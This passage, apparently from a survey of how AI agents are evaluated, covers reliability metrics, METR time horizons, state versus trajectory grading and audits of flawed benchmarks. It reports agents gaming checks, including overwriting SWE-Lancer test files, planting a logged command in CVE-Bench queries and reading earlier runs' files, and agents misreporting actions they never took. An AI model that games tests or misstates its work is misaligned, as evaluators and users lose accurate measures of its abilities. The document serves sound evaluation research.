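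*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, concludes that independent compounding is a useful baseline but not an established law. Long runs seem to go either well or badly wrong, and researchers can't yet predict which. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) offers a partial explanation: agents reuse an early mistake, such as a missing filter in a database query, as if it were correct, and patch the results locally rather than recheck the assumption. The final output can then be internally consistent but wrong.

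The formula has another problem when the agent chooses its own steps, because $N$ isn't fixed. Wang and colleagues note that repeated failures can turn a twenty-operation task into an eighty-operation one. A careful agent may also add steps to check its work. Accuracy per step is therefore a poor basis for comparing agents, and evaluators do better to measure directly how often whole runs succeed.

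The formula is more useful for setting a design target. For an even chance of completing a million independent steps without an error, an agent's error rate must be no higher than about 0.7 per million steps. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) aims for rates this low by breaking a task into the smallest possible pieces, so that each agent handles one simple step at a time. If a developer chooses the pieces in advance, though, the agents lose much of the control over the task that made the problem hard.

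### Success at least once, and success every time

Two measures summarise repeated runs of a task. pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ runs succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all $k$ succeed. If the agent succeeds with probability $p$ in each independent run of a task, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k \qquad\qquad \text{pass\textasciicircum}k = p^k$$

The figure for a benchmark is the average over its tasks.

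Evaluators don't know $p$ and have to estimate both measures from a limited number of runs. Suppose an agent attempts a task $n$ times and succeeds $c$ times. The standard estimators give the chance of each result if somebody picked $k$ of those $n$ runs at random:

$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}} \qquad\qquad \widehat{\text{pass\textasciicircum}k} = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

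Here $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose $k$ runs out of $n$, and $\binom{c}{k}$ is the number of those choices that contain only successes. Both estimators need at least $k$ runs, and both are unbiased, meaning they are right on average. Putting the observed success rate straight into $p^k$ gives too high a figure on average. With 8 successes in 10 runs, that method gives a pass^5 of 33%, while the unbiased estimate is $56/252$, or 22%. Either figure is rough for a single task, so a benchmark needs many tasks as well as repeated runs.

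Two agents with the same average score can differ greatly on these measures. One might always solve the same 80% of tasks and always fail the rest, while the other has an 80% chance of solving each task. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) captures this difference with outcome consistency, which is $(2p-1)^2$ averaged over tasks, where $p$ is the agent's probability of solving a given task. For a single task, the value is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time.

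| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 80% | 80% |
| pass@5 | 80% | 99.97% |
| pass^5 | 80% | 33% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.36 |

The right measure depends on whether failed attempts can be discarded. A programmer can run a coding agent five times and keep the version that passes the tests, so pass@5 is a reasonable guide and Agent B is the better choice. An airline can't choose among attempts after the refunds have been paid. If five passengers send in the same request, all five need to get the right answer, so pass^5 is the closer measure.

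Both agents would still get 20% of refunds wrong. Agent A is easier to manage, because the airline can find out which kinds of request it fails on and send those to clerks. The airline can't sort Agent B's requests this way in advance.

Outcome consistency has to be reported with a success rate, since an agent that fails every task every time also scores 1. Using few runs also inflates the score. With $K$ runs per task, the measured value exceeds the true one by $4p(1-p)/K$ on average, so with five runs Agent B would score about 0.49 instead of 0.36.

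An agent that succeeds in all five runs of a task could still have a true success rate as low as 55%, at the usual 95% confidence level. To show at the same confidence level that an agent fails less than 1% of the time, an evaluator needs about 300 independent runs without a failure.

### Twelve measures of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University took their approach from aviation, nuclear power and other industries in which failures are dangerous. Engineers there define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a given period under given conditions. Rabanser and colleagues argue that this definition can't yet apply to agents, because nobody has settled what counts as a failure, which requests an agent will receive or what conditions it will work in. They instead measure four aspects of an agent's behaviour using twelve metrics, each scored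 from 0 to 1, where higher is better.

| Dimension | Metric | What it measures | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Same result on repeated runs | $C_{\text{out}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t (2\hat p_t - 1)^2$ |
| Consistency | Trajectory, by distribution | Same mix of actions | 1 minus the average Jensen–Shannon divergence between runs |
| Consistency | Trajectory, by sequence | Same order of actions | 1 minus the average normalised edit distance between runs |
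| Consistency | Resources | Same cost, time and number of calls | $C_{\text{res}} = \exp(-\overline{\sigma_r/\mu_r})$ |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools fail | $\min(\text{Acc}_{\text{fault}}/\text{Acc}_0,\ 1)$ |
| Robustness | Environment | Accuracy when data formats change | $\min(\text{Acc}_{\text{pert}}/\text{Acc}_0,\ 1)$ |
| Robustness | Prompt | Accuracy when the request is reworded | $\min(\text{Acc}_{\text{para}}/\text{Acc}_0,\ 1)$ |
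| Predictability | Calibration | Whether 80% confidence means 80% success | 1 minus the average gap between confidence and accuracy |
| Predictability | Discrimination | Whether confidence is higher on successes than on failures | Share of success–failure pairs in the right order |
| Predictability | Brier score | Both of these together | $P_{\text{brier}} = 1 - \frac{1}{T}\sum_i (c_i - y_i)^2$ |
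| Safety | Compliance | How often the agent breaks no rule | $S_{\text{comp}}$ = share of tasks without a violation |
| Safety | Harm severity | How mild the violations are | $S_{\text{harm}} = 1 - E[w \mid \text{violation}]$ |

In these formulas, $T$ is the number of tasks, $\hat p_t$ is the share of runs that succeed on task $t$, and $\text{Acc}_0$ is accuracy under normal conditions. The ratio $\sigma_r/\mu_r$ is the standard deviation of resource use divided by its mean, and the bar denotes an average over the types of resource. The agent's stated confidence is $c_i$, and $y_i$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The weight $w$ is 0.25, 0.5 or 1 for a violation of low, medium or high severity, and a task with several violations gets the weight of the worst one.

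The overall score gives equal weight to consistency, predictability and robustness:

$$\mathcal{R} = \tfrac{1}{3}\left(\mathcal{R}_{\text{Con}} + \mathcal{R}_{\text{Pred}} + \mathcal{R}_{\text{Rob}}\right)$$

The Brier score alone represents predictability. Consistency and robustness are averages of their own metrics, with the two trajectory metrics counting as one.

Safety has a separate score, which is 1 minus the violation rate times the average severity:

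$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{Saf}} = 1 - (1 - S_{\text{comp}})(1 - S_{\text{harm}})$$

Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall score because an average can hide rare disasters. If an agent commits a violation of the highest severity in 1% of tasks and is otherwise faultless, its safety score is 0.99. Those violations would lower an average of four dimensions by a quarter of a percentage point. They recommend treating any decline in safety as a hard constraint. An agent with minor violations in 4% of tasks can also score 0.99, so the safety score alone doesn't distinguish the two agents. An airline should therefore check the rate and severity of violations separately.

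### What the Princeton study found

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The newest included GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. The models worked on 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web browsing, file reading and multi-step reasoning. They also handled 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench, a subset that other researchers had checked for grading errors.

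Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers set the temperature to zero where a model allowed it, to reduce the randomness in its choice of words. They then ran the tasks with reworded instructions, with faults in the tools, and with changes to formats such as dates and field names. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, wrote the rewordings and judged whether the agents had broken any rules.

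Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months of releases, while overall reliability rose only a little. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often failed to do so consistently. They tended to choose the same kinds of action from run to run but in a different order. On GAIA, their costs also varied a lot.

Calibration improved clearly in newer models. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA. An airline would need discrimination to send only the doubtful refunds to a clerk. Even on τ-bench, most models' confidence was no better than chance at identifying the tasks they had failed, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. Newer models broke fewer rules, and serious violations were rare. The most common violation on τ-bench was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

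Most agents handled tool faults and changed formats well, but many did worse when the researchers reworded the instructions, especially on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues, who find this counterintuitive, suggest that a reworded airline request still leads to a small set of valid actions, whereas on the open web a slightly different reading can start a very different search.

The way they injected faults may explain part of the contrast. Their software selects 20% of tool calls for a fault but retries each of those calls up to three times, with success rates of 30%, 50% and 70%, before returning an error to the agent. According to their published pseudocode, only about 2% of calls ($0.2 \times 0.7 \times 0.5 \times 0.3$) end in a fault that reaches the agent. At that rate, about four in five runs with ten tool calls would contain no visible fault, whereas a reworded instruction affects the whole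 run.

The faults are also easy to handle, because a call that fails in this set-up never took effect. In a real payment system, the money can move even if the confirmation is lost. Wang and colleagues cite UndoBench, a test in which simply retrying after a lost confirmation duplicated the action in 53% of trials. A refund agent that does well on the Princeton fault test could therefore still pay a passenger twice.

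Rewording a task can also change how hard it is. One published example asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A reworded version mentions France and asks about Paris, which gives away two steps of the reasoning. If other rewordings make tasks easier in this way, the study underestimates how sensitive agents are to wording. If some leave out details, the study overestimates that sensitivity.

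Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their two benchmarks cover a small part of what agents do, and that they tried only one harness on each. The τ-bench results are also imprecise because they come from only 26 tasks. An accuracy of 80% would have a standard error of up to about 8 percentage points, however many times the agent repeats each task.

The safety results depend on GPT-4o's judgement of models that are mostly newer than it is. The severity weights are also lenient. The judge's instructions list exposing personal data as "high" severity, with a score from 6 to 8 out of 10, but the formula treats scores in that range as medium and gives them a weight of 0.5. This could partly explain why the violations look mild.

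Rabanser and colleagues accept that a model that is always right is also perfectly consistent and needs no separate measure of reliability, but they point out that current models are far from perfect. A weak agent that fails the same tasks every time gets a high consistency score, and it can lose points as it begins to solve some of them. The flat trend in consistency may therefore be partly due to older models that failed consistently. This doesn't explain the weak discrimination or the trouble with rewording, which are problems for anyone who wants to leave an agent unattended.

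Rabanser and colleagues argue that more autonomous agents should be held to a higher standard of reliability. In their view, an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest could be useful as an assistant if a reviewer catches its failures, but is unacceptable if nobody reviews its work.

### METR's time horizon and the choice of success rate

METR measures reliability against the length of a task instead of the number of steps. Its researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then have models attempt the same tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and its 80% time horizon is the length at which it succeeds four times out of five. Both lengths refer to how long the task takes a skilled person, not how long the model spends working.

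To find the horizon, METR fits a logistic curve, which makes the chance of success fall smoothly as the logarithm of the human time $t$ increases. One way to write it is

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h_{50})^{\beta}}$$

where $h_{50}$ is the 50% horizon and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls. Measuring length in human time avoids the problem of agents that take different numbers of steps through the same task.

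A model's measured time horizon depends heavily on the success rate required. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page METR updates as it tests new models, puts the 50% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from spring 2026, at 16 hours or more. At an 80% success rate, the model's horizon is about 3 hours.

An airline would want a success rate much higher than 80%, because 80% would mean 2,000 wrong refunds in every 10,000. If the 50% and 80% horizons are exactly 16 and 3 hours, the curve has a $\beta$ of about 0.83 and implies a 99% horizon of roughly 4 minutes. If the model were instead equally likely to fail in each hour of human work, the 99% horizon would be about 14 minutes, but the 80% horizon would be about 5 hours, longer than METR found. Independent compounding therefore fits badly here too. Both 99% figures are extrapolations, and they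 differ enough to show that the published horizons are weak evidence about very reliable work.

The horizon is also an average over tasks of similar length. An agent with an 80% horizon of 3 hours might always solve the same 80% of three-hour tasks, like Agent A, or solve each of them 80% of the time, like Agent B. Evaluators still need repeated runs to tell these apart.

### How far to trust the horizon figures

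METR gave a minimum for Mythos Preview because it considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it had. When a model solves most of the longest tasks, there are too few failures to show the task length at which its success rate drops to half.

Changing the tasks can also change the estimates. When METR (2026) switched to a larger task set, called Time Horizon 1.1, the estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. The estimated doubling time of horizons since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days. The results also depend on whether runs in which the model cheats count as successes.

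The human times are uncertain too. METR averages the times of people who completed a task and treats the result as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis with this uncertainty included, and the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The source is a pseudonymous blog post with code mostly written by AI, but the code is public.

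In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that a task's difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. He found that difficulty is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to linear elsewhere. A model's horizon can therefore grow from 3 to 30 minutes with much less improvement than it needs to grow from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The flat stretch is also a reason to distrust the 99% figures above, since both fall within it.

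METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds in the rest of its title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR has since added tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, as well as more open-ended work. Models did worse where the work called for judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

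Agents score lower on real work than on METR's main tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete the company's own research tasks unaided. Between March and October, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. By these estimates, the agents' 50% horizon on OpenAI's own work was below about four hours in October.

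In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam takes such data as proof that METR's chart badly overstates what AI can do. He argues that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because a program has to be able to grade them. This plausibly explains much of the gap, and the weaker results METR found on open-ended work support it. But OpenAI's figures cover different tasks and models, and the company itself estimated both success and human time. The figures support the narrower conclusion that a horizon measured on one kind of task does not carry over to another.

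OpenAI's results also vary widely by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training, 35% of those that involved launching it, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. An airline would therefore learn more about its refund agent from several hundred repeated runs on its own kinds of request than from the underlying model's time horizon.

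## What should be graded: the answer, the path or the state left behind?

An evaluator can grade the drafting assistant by comparing its letter with the fare conditions, because the letter is all the assistant produces. The refund agent's messages are only part of its work, and it may write "refund issued" without issuing the refund. It may also issue the refund without checking who is asking for it, or issue it correctly but alter another passenger's booking in the process.

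*From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a general shift in evaluation from judging the quality of answers to judging whether a system reached the intended final state.

An evaluator can match the agent's final answer against an expected one, compare the final state with the required one, or inspect the trajectory, but each method misses some failures.

| What the agent did | Matching the answer | Comparing the final state | Inspecting the trajectory |
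|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote "refund issued" but paid nothing | Misses it | Catches it | Catches it |
| Paid without checking identity | Misses it | Misses it | Catches it |
| Paid correctly but altered another booking | Misses it | Catches it if the comparison covers other bookings | Catches it if the tool calls show the change |
| Paid correctly but misstated the fare rules | May catch it | Misses it | Catches it if the grader compares messages with the rules |
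| Cancelled the wrong seat, then restored it | Misses it | Misses it | Catches it |

Inspecting the trajectory catches the most failures, but it can't replace the state check, because a trajectory contains only what the agent saw and did. If the payment service reports "success" and the transfer then fails, the trajectory looks perfect, and only the payment records show that the passenger never got the money.

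### Checking the final state step by step

A state check needs a known starting state. For the refund, the evaluator sets up a test copy of the airline's systems with the passenger's booking, the fare conditions, the original payment and some unrelated bookings. The copy also needs a fixed date, since the right to a refund may depend on how much time is left before departure.

OSWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate ordinary computer programs, relied on live websites. Zhu and colleagues found that changes to those sites had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in its Chrome browser section. As a result, one agent's success rate there appeared 28 percentage points too low.

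The evaluator then lists every acceptable end state. If the rules allow either a card refund or a voucher, and the passenger would take either, both must pass. Designers can overlook some. Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, "failed" a booking task on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, because it found a loophole in the airline's policy. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes the model's solution as better for the user than the expected one. An airline that lost money through the loophole might not count that as a success, so the evaluator has to decide beforehand whose interests define success.

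The check must also look at the result itself, not at a sign of it. CVE-Bench tests whether agents can exploit security flaws in websites. In one attack, the agent makes a database pause and infers its contents from the delay. To detect this attack, the benchmark searched the database log for the pause command. But the command can appear in the log without running, so agents could pass by adding it anywhere in a query. Zhu and colleagues found that this had inflated performance by 32.5%.

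Records that should have stayed the same need a check of their own. Let $R$ be the records that the task may change and $U$ all the others. If $s_0$ is the state before the run, $s_T$ the state after it and $G$ the set of acceptable end states, the agent passes when

$$s_T^{R} \in G \quad \text{and} \quad s_T^{U} = s_0^{U}$$

An evaluator who checks only the passenger's own booking drops the condition on $U$ and misses side effects elsewhere. Some records in $U$, such as access logs and timestamps, change in every run. The evaluator has to exclude these or no agent will pass, but side effects in the excluded records can then go unnoticed.

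The evaluator resets everything before the next task. If an earlier run's refund is still in the records, the next agent can do nothing and pass a check for a completed refund. Leftover files can also reveal answers. In some internal tests, Anthropic saw Claude gain an unfair advantage by reading the saved code history of earlier runs. Leftover files can also lower scores, for example by filling the disk so that several runs fail. Because those runs fail for the same reason, they aren't independent, and the usual estimates of pass^k require independent runs.

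### Changes that the agent can't take back

Comparing only the starting and ending states misses any change that the agent made and then reversed. An agent that cancels the wrong airline seat and then restores it ends the test in the correct state, but in the airline's real system, another customer might have bought the seat in between.

An internal note on a booking is easy to undo. A cancelled seat or a payment may be recoverable, but only for a while or at a cost. An email that reveals one passenger's details to another cannot be undone. When changes are easy to undo, grading the final state is usually enough. Otherwise, an evaluator should grade each action as the agent takes it, using what the agent knew at that point.

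This requires a test environment that records every payment and outgoing message in a separate log the agent can't edit. Otherwise a later correction can hide the original mistake.

*Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) divides an agent's actions into reading, writing and communicating, and proposes that evaluators check whether each write is reversible. In its formal model, only writes change the state of the environment. That seems too narrow for judging what an agent can undo, because a passenger who receives a written promise of a refund may act on it even if no airline record has changed.

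### How an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the tasks

State checks are weak when the right course is to refuse, because an agent that does nothing also passes. In τ-bench, 38% of the airline tasks are impossible, and the grader passes those if the database is unchanged at the end. An agent that returned nothing therefore scored 38%, while a GPT-4o agent that attempted the tasks scored 35%, according to Zhu and colleagues.

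When a passenger asks for a refund on a non-refundable ticket, the correct outcome is that they keep the booking and get no money. An agent that does nothing also leaves the booking and payment unchanged, so checking the final state can't distinguish a justified refusal from inactivity. The grader also has to confirm that the agent looked up the fare conditions and explained the refusal to the passenger.

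A smaller flaw affects another 2% of the airline tasks, where the grader searches the agent's reply for a piece of text from the database. An agent can pass these tasks by copying out the entire database. An agent that exploited both flaws would score 40% without understanding any request. Only 6% of the tasks in τ-bench's retail section are impossible by design, so an agent that does nothing would score far lower there. Scores on the airline tasks should be compared with the 38% that an agent would get by doing nothing.

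### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Zhu and colleagues wrote a checklist to help benchmark builders find such faults. They based it on 17 agentic benchmarks that leading AI companies used or that had won academic awards, on faults other researchers had reported, and on their own experience building benchmarks. The checklist covers task validity, outcome validity and reporting.

| Part | Subject | What the benchmark's builders should do |
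|---|---|---|
| Task validity | Tools | State the versions of tools; keep outside services available and within their usage limits; stop the run if a service fails |
| Task validity | Environment | Clear old data before each task; keep the answers out of the agent's reach; freeze the environment |
| Task validity | Set-up | Verify the correct answers and the tasks; write an automatic solver that passes; investigate odd results in pilot runs |
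| Outcome validity | Text matching | Accept equivalent wording and extra words; handle "not"; block guesses and lists of every possible answer |
| Outcome validity | LLM judges | Document accuracy, self-consistency and agreement with people; resist attempts to manipulate the judge |
| Outcome validity | Tests of code | Verify the tests and measure how much code they cover; include unusual inputs and every branch; remove random failures |
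| Outcome validity | Final state | Include all acceptable end states; check unrelated records; make the required state too complex to reach by chance |
| Outcome validity | Reasoning tasks | State the answer format; make guessing unlikely; choose quality scores that agents can't game |
| Reporting | Openness | Publish the tasks and the evaluation software; guard against leaks into training data; define the ability the benchmark tests |
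| Reporting | Known flaws | Describe attempts to fix them and estimate their effect |
| Reporting | Results | Give statistical significance, guidance on interpretation and scores for simple baselines |

The researchers then scored ten of the benchmarks, which cover software, cybersecurity, general assistance and the control of websites and computers. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven in outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in their reporting. Eight came with no acknowledgement of weaknesses in their design or implementation.

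A flawed benchmark can score agents too low or too high. OSWorld's scores were too low, while KernelBench, which tests agents on writing fast code for graphics processors, overstated the share of correct solutions by about 31 percentage points. Its tests varied the numbers they fed into the code but not the shape or memory layout of the data. The largest error was in SWE-Lancer, where an agent could overwrite the test files and score 100% without solving a task.

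The count of seven includes any benchmark with at least one such flaw, even if most of its tasks are sound. Zhu and colleagues note that later versions may differ from the ones they examined. They also tested the checklist on CVE-Bench during development, where it reduced overestimated performance by 33 percentage points.

The outcome checks concern results. An airline benchmark could satisfy all of them and still pass an agent that pays without checking identity.

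### Two audits of coding benchmarks

Coding benchmarks check state by running tests on the files an agent has edited. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from public software projects. An agent sees a description of a fault and the code as it was before the repair, but not the tests. Three experts reviewed each problem before the benchmark came out in 2024.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a new audit of 138 of these problems (27.6%). OpenAI chose problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and at least six software engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in about 82 of the 138 (59.4%).

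In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution doesn't need. One set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the description, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description. A further 5.1% had other faults.

The 59.4% figure applies only to problems that were hard for o3. If all the other problems were sound, 16.4% of the benchmark would be faulty. Selecting hard problems also made the audit more likely to include tests that reject correct work, since these make a model fail, than tests that accept wrong work and let it pass. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier research that found such false passes in 5.2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

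OpenAI also found that every leading model it tested could reproduce the original repair, or exact wording from the description, for some problems. Its GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. In one case, the model's reasoning referred to the software release that introduced a parameter the tests required but the description didn't mention. A faulty test like this rewards a model for having memorized the original repair.

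OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks, but has since withdrawn that recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks, on which the best pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. AI agents investigated those tasks and a researcher made the final decisions, classing 200 as broken (27.4% of the public tasks). Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and their count of broken tasks was 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

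This selection is broader than a list of one model's failures, but neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter cleared. The best model passed 80.3% of the benchmark, so it must have passed some broken tasks, amounting to at least 7.7% of the benchmark by the agents' count and 14.4% by the engineers'. Weak tests could explain some of these passes. The engineers identified tests that accept incomplete work as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents did so in 4.1%.

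*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a separate audit of the whole set. Its author judged 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable because of ambiguities or overly narrow tests. OpenAI's figures are similar when weak tests are left out, with the agents counting 23% and the engineers 25%. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the ranking service Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

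### Should evaluators grade the path?

An agent can reach the right state while breaking the rules, which Cao and colleagues call a corrupt success. To find these cases, they compare four pairs of things in each run:

- the data that the tools returned, and what the agent told the user about them;
- the written policy, and what the agent said the policy was;
- the written policy, and what the agent did;
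- the actions the agent claimed to have taken, and the calls it made.

Each comparison must hold at every step, so a single false sentence fails the run. Two further checks cover whether the agent respected the user's wishes and answered their questions.

The researchers applied these checks to three models (GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3) on τ-bench's airline and retail tasks, with four runs per task. Between 27% and 78% of the runs that the benchmark counted as successes failed at least one check. Requiring runs to pass the checks as well lowered the share of tasks that the models completed in all four runs from 18–58% to 2–24%, and changed the models' ranking.

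*Willful Disobedience* (2026) reports a similar result from AgentPex, a tool that looks for broken rules in trajectories. Of 58 runs in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned a perfect score on τ²-bench, 48 (83%) contained at least one violation. But 449 of 723 recorded violations were of one rule, which forbids writing to the user and calling a tool in the same message. Breaking that rule doesn't necessarily change the outcome, whereas an agent that skips an identity check could send money to a stranger. A count of runs with any violation is hard to interpret until evaluators separate the rules by their consequences.

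*An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (Zhou, Woo and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason to inspect the path. A failed run may contain good recovery from errors, which an evaluator who sees only the result would miss.

The main objection to grading the path is that agents find valid paths the test's designer didn't expect. Anthropic has found that checking for a fixed sequence of tool calls is too rigid, and recommends grading what an agent produced instead. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* gives similar advice for complex tasks. Cao and colleagues, who favour inspecting the procedure, also found tasks in τ-bench whose definitions left out valid paths.

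The refund can be handled correctly in many ways. Suppose the agent must first check the passenger's identity, open the booking and read the fare conditions, then cancel the seat and pay the refund, and finally write to the passenger. The first three steps can be done in any order, and so can the next two, which gives $3! \times 2! = 12$ valid orders. A grader that accepts only one reference path would reject 11 of them.

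Much of this dispute depends on whether a rule about the path is part of the task. The airline requires an identity check before a payment, and skipping it is a failure even if the person turns out to be the passenger. The airline has no reason to care whether the agent reads the fare conditions before or after opening the booking. An evaluator should therefore grade the identity check but not the order of the look-ups.

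### Required and forbidden events in the refund

An evaluator can express the important rules as events that must happen and events that must not, and require a specific order only where the airline's policy requires one.

| | Refundable fare | Non-refundable fare |
|---|---|---|
| Required | Successful identity check before any payment; a look at the fare conditions before the agent cancels or pays; one refund of the right amount; a truthful confirmation | A look at the fare conditions; a message that explains the refusal |
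| Forbidden | A second refund; a change to another booking; disclosure of another passenger's data | Any refund; a cancellation the passenger hasn't agreed to; a change to another booking |

Under this design, all 12 orders pass and the agent that skips the identity check fails. The agent that does nothing on a non-refundable fare also fails, because it neither reads the conditions nor explains the refusal.

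The wording of the events matters, though. If the grader requires only a call to the identity tool, an agent can make the call, receive the reply "no match" and pay anyway, so the required event has to be a successful check. But if the passenger has already logged in to a verified account, an agent would fail under a rule requiring a particular tool because it skipped a needless step. The evaluator should specify what the agent must establish and accept any sound way of establishing it.

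Anthropic publishes an illustrative refund test that combines several graders. It requires calls that verify the customer's identity, process a refund of no more than 100 and send a confirmation. It also checks that the ticket is "resolved" and the refund "processed", and asks an LLM judge whether the agent showed empathy, explained the resolution clearly and relied on the policy it had looked up. The example would accept a refund of 100 on a fare of 60. It doesn't require the identity check to come before the payment, and it doesn't check whether the agent changed other customers' records. An airline that adapted the test would need to add checks for all three problems.

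A list of forbidden events can't cover every possible mistake, so evaluators still need to check unrelated records for changes. If the agent changed somebody's meal order, this check will catch it even if nobody thought to forbid that.

Anthropic recommends partial credit, because an agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to make the payment is better than one that fails at once. Partial credit is useful during development, but it shouldn't offset a forbidden event, since a polite message does not make up for a payment to the wrong person. Cao and colleagues apply this principle by rejecting a run that fails any check, however well it did on the others.

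### Language models as judges of trajectories

A program can confirm that a payment came after an identity check, but it is much harder to write one that decides whether a message explained a refusal truthfully. People can decide this, but reading thousands of trajectories is slow and expensive, so evaluators often use an LLM judge.

The share of verdicts on which a judge agrees with people can be misleading. Suppose 90% of refund runs are acceptable and a judge approves every run. It agrees with a careful human grader 90% of the time but never finds a fault. Chance-corrected measures such as Cohen's kappa allow for this:

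$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each grader approves a run. Both are 0.9 in this example, so kappa is 0.

Zhou and colleagues compared a model judge with three human experts on evaluation software, not agents' trajectories. The judge picked the same overall winner as the human majority in 39 of 40 comparisons. On single aspects of quality, it agreed in 150 of 200 judgements (75%), but in only half of those about the quality of the evaluation plans. The experts preferred one of the two systems in 79.5% of comparisons, so a judge that always chose that system would have done about as well on the single aspects.

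Many evaluations give readers no way to tell how reliable the grading was. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) surveyed 55 papers on agent evaluation and found that 26 reported no chance-corrected measure of agreement. Roughly 80% used an unsuitable or incomplete measure, or none. Caban chose the papers partly to illustrate known kinds of failure, so these proportions probably don't apply to the whole field.

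Caban's main argument is that errors in the tasks, the simulated users and the grading compound. If $V_1$, $V_2$ and $V_3$ are the shares of valid signal that survive each stage, the share that survives all three is

$$V_{\text{total}} \leq V_1 \times V_2 \times V_3$$

Losses of 30%, 20% and 25% would then leave at most $0.7 \times 0.8 \times 0.75 = 42\%$. Caban presents this as a heuristic, and it is best treated as one, because there is no agreed method for measuring "valid signal" as a percentage. Caban could not estimate $V_3$ for any of the benchmarks examined, mostly because they grade with a fixed rule and have no second grader to compare it with. A fixed rule is consistent but can still be wrong every time, as τ-bench's was for the agent that did nothing. Evaluators therefore need to compare rules with human verdicts, just as they do with LLM judges.

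Agreement also can't expose an error that all the graders share. KC (2026), in *BabelJudge*, avoids relying on human verdicts by taking a good trajectory, damaging it in a known way and asking the judge which version is better. There are nine kinds of damage:

- a wrong value in a tool call;
- a missing value that the tool needs;
- a nonsense value added to a call;
- the wrong tool;
- an invented tool call;
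- a missing intermediate step;
- an altered tool result;
- a run cut off halfway;
- a run padded with repeated steps, to see whether the judge prefers length.

KC has no published results for trajectories. The published figures come from pairs of ordinary texts judged by one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, with ten source texts in each of four languages. In English, the judge preferred the undamaged text 81.5% of the time, but it gave the same verdict only 63% of the time when the two texts swapped places. This suggests that small judges can be unreliable, but it is weak evidence of how the best current models would grade a refund. The method also assumes that every alteration makes a trajectory worse. Removing an intermediate step might only make the trajectory shorter, and a judge would then be right to prefer the shorter version.

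KC also cites earlier findings that judges favour output from their own model family. In the study of corrupt successes, GPT-5 was both the judge and one of the three agents, so comparing it with the other two calls for some caution, though Cao and colleagues examined 131 of the cases by hand.

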